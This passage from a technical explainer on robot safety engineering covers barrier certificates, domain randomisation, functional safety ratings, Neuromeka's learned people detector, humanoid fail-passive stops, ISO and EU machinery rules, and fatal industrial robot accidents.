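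All of this evidence comes from a simulator. To use the method on a physical arm, an engineer would still have to measure how much the simulator's behavior differs from the arm's, which Sangeerth and colleagues also leave to future work.

### Carrying a certificate from a simple model to a real robot

It is much easier to find a barrier function for a moving point than for a whole arm. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, propose a way to reuse one. If b₁ is the barrier function of the simple model, the more complex robot gets

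b₂(x₂) = b₁(x₁) − φ(V(x₁, x₂))

Here x₂ is the state of the complex robot, x₁ is the closest matching state of the simple model, V measures the mismatch between them, and φ converts the mismatch into a safety margin.

The margin has to shrink quickly enough as the mismatch shrinks. In the simplest case, the mismatch V decays at a rate c, the barrier condition has the constant α, and modelling errors can lower the barrier at a rate of up to r × V. A margin of

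φ(V) = r × V / (c − α)

is then sufficient. With c = 10, α = 4 and r = 3 per second, a mismatch of 4 centimetres requires a margin of 2 centimetres. If the mismatch decays more slowly than α, no margin proportional to V will do. An arm that follows its simple model sluggishly therefore also has to approach obstacles more cautiously.

Bousias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that flew between spherical obstacles without hitting any. The test hardly involved the margin, although they take the result as support for it. The simple model was a point with exactly the drone's position and velocity, so the mismatch and the margin were both zero throughout.

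The proof also assumes that every command meets the barrier condition on the simple model, but a barrier function guarantees only that at least one command does, and the complex robot may be unable to carry out that command. For example, a point mass can accelerate immediately in any direction, but a drone can push only along its own axis, so a drone leaning towards an obstacle has to turn before it can push away.

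The method can save the work of designing a new barrier function, but somebody would still have to measure the gap to obtain c and r for the arm at the bench.

### Domain randomisation

Developers who train robots in simulation often deal with the gap without measuring it. One method, *domain randomisation*, varies the simulator's physics between training runs, for example by drawing new values for friction, delay and the weight of the part. A policy that works on many different simulated arms is more likely to work on the real one. The method often improves performance on the physical robot and requires little or no real data.

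Training a policy in a simulator with randomized properties does not bound the error, because training rewards good performance on average. Suppose the simulator draws the weight of a part evenly between 1 and 3 kilograms, and the trained policy drops every part heavier than 2.9 kilograms. The policy then succeeds in 95% of simulated runs, and further training may do little to change that. If one compartment of the tray holds parts that weigh 2.95 kilograms, the real arm drops all of them. A worst-case check over the same range of weights would have rejected the motion.

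The developer could test the finished policy in 1,375 random simulations. If none of them fails, then with 99.9999% confidence at most 1% of such simulations would fail. But this bound applies only to simulations drawn from the parameter ranges the developer chose. The real arm may have more friction than any simulated one, or a loose cable that the simulator doesn't model.

Domain randomisation and measured bounds work well together. Recordings from the arm show which ranges of friction, delay and weight the simulator should cover, and a policy trained on those ranges will probably need fewer corrections from the safety filter. The filter should still use the measured disturbance bound, however well the policy performs in simulation.

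## What changes when the robot is deployed

Suppose the arm at the bench has a correct proof, a measured disturbance bound and suitable contact limits, and a factory then runs it for several years. During that time the brakes will wear, the camera may fail, a technician may fit a different gripper and someone may move the table. Any of these changes can break an assumption of the proof.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers specify how a robot recovers when an assumption behind its guarantee fails. The table gives examples for the bench.

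| What changes | Effect on the example arm | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera keeps sending its last image | In half a second, a hand moves 0.8 m unseen | A timer that stops the arm when no new image arrives |
| The brakes wear, and a stop takes 0.4 s instead of 0.3 | The separation distance is 0.21 m too short | A braking test at the start of each shift |
| A technician fits a gripper that is 10 cm longer | The tip can be 10 cm outside the space the software checks | A code on the tool that the arm reads before it moves |
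| Someone moves the table, and the fixture can now trap a hand | The blunt-contact limit should fall from 1.37 to 0.48 m/s | A switch that detects the table's position |
| A software fault skips the safety check | Unchecked commands reach the motors | A second processor with separately written software |

### How often a safety function may fail

*Functional safety* is the branch of engineering that deals with faults in protective equipment. Engineers divide a safety function into detection (a sensor), evaluation (a controller) and reaction (whatever stops the machine), and estimate how often each part would fail and leave people unprotected. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these estimates into performance levels from a to e. Level d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e less than one per ten million.

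According to Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a rating also depends on whether a second channel takes over when the first fails, what share of dangerous failures the system detects by itself, and how well it resists causes that disable both channels at once. They cite a Siemens example of an emergency stop in which the button contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller with its input and output modules 5.0, and two switches that cut the motor power 1.45. The total is about 7.4, or one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years of continuous operation, which is easily good enough for level e.

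Redundancy helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a sensor fails dangerously once in a million hours, and that nobody notices until the yearly inspection. With two such sensors that fail independently, the rate at which both are out of action is about

(10⁻⁶)² × 8,760 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The cautious figure in the method Ding and colleagues describe is that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both sensors. If so, shared causes add 10⁻⁷ double failures per hour, more than ten times as many as independent failures do. Two identical cameras pointed at the same shiny part could easily fail together. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) mentions that reflections and dust disrupt robots' perception in factories.

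An algorithm that computes every reachable set correctly still has no rating when it runs on an ordinary computer with an ordinary camera, because nobody has established how often the computer's memory corrupts a number, the operating system delays the check or the camera freezes, or how many of these faults the system would detect. Ding and colleagues treat their own robot the same way. Its laser scanner stops it in front of obstacles, but they leave this stop out of the safety argument. They also claim no rating for the industrial control software they installed, because it runs on a standard computer.

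Testing can't easily make up for a missing rating. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a system would have to run for three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is about 340 years for a single arm. Failure rates describe only random hardware faults. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day, so the standards address such mistakes by setting rules for how developers write and test the software.

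At the bench, an engineer could set the outer limits with rated equipment, such as a speed limiter and a scanner that stops the arm when someone comes too close. An unrated reachability check could run inside those limits. It might make contact rarer or gentler, but the engineer can't use it to argue that the system meets level d. Because the rated limits have to be safe on their own, the arm loses some of the efficiency that these checks achieve in experiments.

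### Judging the application

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066, formerly a separate document. It treats collaboration as a property of the application, not of the robot. An arm with rounded covers and sensitive joints may be suitable for handing over foam blocks but not kitchen knives, so buying an arm sold as "collaborative" does little to establish that an application is safe. The integrator, the company that turns the arm into a working cell, also has to assess the gripper, the parts, the fixture and the worker's position.

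Where the safety argument permits contact, the integrator normally measures the contact force to check it. The device is a plate on a spring, with a soft layer on top and a force sensor underneath. The integrator chooses the spring and soft layer to imitate a particular body part, fixes the device where the robot's arm could trap that part, and drives the arm into it. A pressure-sensitive film shows whether a corner concentrates the force on a small area.

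The whole force curve matters, not only its peak. Suppose the limits for a hand are 280 newtons in the first half second and 140 after that. If the force peaks at 240 newtons and then settles at 160, the impact is acceptable, but the arm fails the test because the sustained force is too high. Slowing the arm would lower the peak but might not change the 160 newtons, so the arm needs a lower force limit or has to back off after a collision.

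For an arm that keeps learning, the integrator should measure the worst impact the safety settings permit, with the heaviest part and at the highest speed. The result remains valid when a worker corrects the program, as long as safety-rated functions enforce those settings. A new gripper or a moved fixture still requires new measurements.

### A learned safety monitor on a production line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes a factory run in which a neural network was used to detect people. The robot maker Neuromeka installed two unfenced six-joint arms on its electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea. The arms inserted three cables into each motor and soldered them, while workers came to load parts and collect the finished motors.

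Ten times a second, the network used data from a laser scanner to predict which 5-centimetre cubes of space contained an obstacle. If obstacles filled more than 0.1% of the *stop zone*, which covered the arms' workspace, the arms stopped. If obstacles exceeded that share only in the *slow-down zone*, which extended 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, the arms slowed to 70% of their normal speed.

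Several measures backed up the network. A conventional controller enforced the joint speed limits, the arms had a built-in collision stop, and they worked below most people's head height.

The system ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages, and produced 108 motors. Of 324 cable operations, 322 succeeded. Each motor took 159 seconds on average, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Neuromeka's researchers also replayed recordings from the production of ten motors with workers present. The monitor added 9% to the production time, while a simple rule that stopped the arms whenever the scanner detected anything within 0.2 metres of the table added 23%.

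These results are good for production, but the evidence for safety is much weaker. Even if the run had no dangerous failures, it would only show, with 95% confidence, that they happen at most once every 1.7 hours on average. The researchers describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

Some of its settings would also worry an assessor. The network has to mark nine of the stop zone's 8,910 cubes before the arms stop, and a few fingers might not fill that many. A hand moving at 2.0 metres per second can cross 0.3 metres of slow-down zone in 0.15 seconds, which is less time than two updates take. The researchers calculate that the arms would have to slow to about 43% of their normal speed, instead of 70%, to keep contact with the face within its energy limit.

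A further concern is that the training data included no real people. The simulations used boxes of random size instead, and the researchers used the real recordings, less than eight minutes in all, to teach the network that the space was empty. This reduced false alarms from cables and tubing, but it might also have taught the network to ignore a hand that looks like a cable or tube to the scanner.

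In a replay of the recordings, a stop zone that grows with the arm's speed added 11% to the production time. The settings assume that the arms stop within 10 milliseconds and 5 millimetres. From 1 metre per second, that would mean braking at about ten times the acceleration of gravity. If the arms took 0.187 seconds to stop, like the arm in the SaRA experiments, a hand moving at 2.0 metres per second would get another 0.35 metres closer before they stopped. A realistic stopping time would therefore require a larger zone, which would probably slow production more.

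### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The example arm can always cut its power as a last resort because its brakes then hold it still, but a humanoid robot that lost power would fall over. A 35-kilogram robot that is 1.3 metres tall, with its centre of mass halfway up, would hit the floor with about 220 joules of energy. That is about 450 times the blunt-contact limit for a hand, and the robot could hit anyone within about 1.3 metres.

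Standards for machines distinguish a *category 0* stop, which removes power immediately, from a *category 1* stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. In both cases, the stopped machine needs no energy or computation to stay safe. A standing humanoid, however, is safe only while its balance software works. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the *fail-passive gap*.

To find the gap, they built as much of a safety chain as they could from rated parts. A Unitree G1 humanoid carried a small cube between two stations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a rated controller sent stop commands by radio, using numbered messages and a timer to detect a lost connection. In the Siemens example, two switches cut the power at this point. Here, the robot's software has to bring it to a balanced stand. Nobody has established a failure rate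 for that software, so the complete chain has no rating.

The stop is also slow. The curtain, the controller, the radio link and the robot's receiver together take up to 0.12 seconds, and the robot then needs between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stand still. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, based on the longest measured radio delay of 39 milliseconds. But the timer allows a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before the connection counts as lost, which raises the worst case to nearly 1.3 seconds. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the curtain then has to be 2.0 metres from the robot instead of 1.8, plus any allowance for the robot's own movement.

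A legged robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, and braking harder can push it further off balance than its software can correct. The distance to the light curtain therefore has to allow for the slowest stop, which begins mid-step.

Ding and colleagues interrupted the radio connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot always came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging, but a robot that falls in one stop out of five could also stop twelve times in a row without falling.

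### Knowing when a humanoid can still stop

For an arm, the braking-based check relies on the premise that a stopped robot is safe. A humanoid needs a different end state and a way to know whether it can still get there. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, use a standing pose with both feet firmly on the ground, and define

V(x) = the probability that the stop controller, starting in state x, reaches this pose in time without a fall or forbidden collision

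The robot is in its *safe-stoppable envelope* as long as V(x) is at least a chosen threshold α. Nobody can compute V exactly for a humanoid, so Sun and colleagues start a simulated robot in many states taken from its normal task, run the stop controller from each, and train a neural network on the outcomes. Most of these stops succeed and add little to the training, so the method takes more samples from regions where the network's earlier predictions were poor, mostly near the edge of the envelope. For the same amount of simulation, this reduced the number of states the network wrongly labelled safe.

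The network can also trigger a stop by itself when its estimate of V falls below α, and Sun and colleagues deployed it on a real G1. But even a high α may allow too many falls. If α is 99% and every stop began right at the threshold, one in a hundred would fail, so a cell that stopped the robot 20 times a day would see a fall every five days. The network also covers only the task and surroundings it was trained for, so it is useful as an early warning but does not provide the failure rate that Ding and colleagues found missing.

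### A robot that sits down

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, encountered the fail-passive gap in practice. An early version had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. Later versions carry the safety controller on board. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety functions meet performance level d. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the emergency stop keeps the actuators powered until the robot can stop without falling. Even so, Agility kept these robots behind barriers.

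Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down in response. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner.

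Sitting down is a sensible response to the fail-passive gap, because a robot resting stably on the floor can lose power without toppling. But the robot has to stay balanced on the way down, and it has to finish before a person reaches it. If sitting down took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot would have to detect them from further away than that.

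Agility says it aims to have its robots work in the same space as people "at a safe distance", which is a form of separation monitoring and does not permit contact. The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but those hours are poor evidence about working beside people because earlier models logged them behind barriers. Even 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure would support an upper limit of only about 46 dangerous failures per million hours, whereas level d requires fewer than one.

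### Standards for balancing robots

According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards do not fit these machines. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, and had become a committee draft by June 2026, so experts can still change it substantially. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* gives the standard's scope as robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. This leaves out homes and shops. A planned second part will cover integrating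 these robots into applications, the level at which collaboration is now judged under ISO 10218.

DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records that work on a European version began in March 2026. Xinhua reports that China has proposed at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028. Until such standards exist, an integrator can rate the light curtain and the controller around a humanoid but has no agreed method for rating the humanoid's stop.

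### What European law requires of machines that learn

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it sets requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must also allow data about its safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year in case an authority asks for proof of conformity.

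An arm that learns handovers inside a fixed envelope fits these rules well, because the envelope defines the movement space and a worker's correction changes only what the arm does within it. An arm that enlarges its own envelope from experience would be much harder to justify, because the learning would change the limit that the law requires someone to define.

The requirement for third-party assessment applies when the self-evolving part itself ensures a safety function. A people detector that keeps learning at the bench would clearly be such a part. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before the machine is sold, like Neuromeka's monitor. A manufacturer would be wise to settle this before designing a cell around such a network.

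### Accidents and the assumptions they broke

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with an accident at a Ford factory in Michigan on 25 January 1979. Robots there fetched parts from shelves. When the automated inventory system had a problem, a worker named Robert Williams climbed into the storage area to fetch parts by hand, and a robot struck and killed him. The system was safe only if nobody was inside while it ran, and the robot could not detect that someone was.

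In November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. News reports at the time said he was inspecting the robot's sensor and that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers. In terms of the safety envelope, the contact was also constrained, because he was trapped between the robot and the belt.

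Neither machine was a collaborative arm or a humanoid, so these deaths don't show how often such robots injure people. But both men were close to the robot because something needed fixing or checking, and at such times people go where a safety argument may assume they won't. Such interventions are often needed. During Neuromeka's run of just over five hours, production stopped three times, once because a solder feeder jammed and twice because the operator had forgotten to load cables. The arm at the bench therefore needs a safe way for someone to reach in and clear a jam, such as a rated switch that keeps the arm at rest until that person has left.
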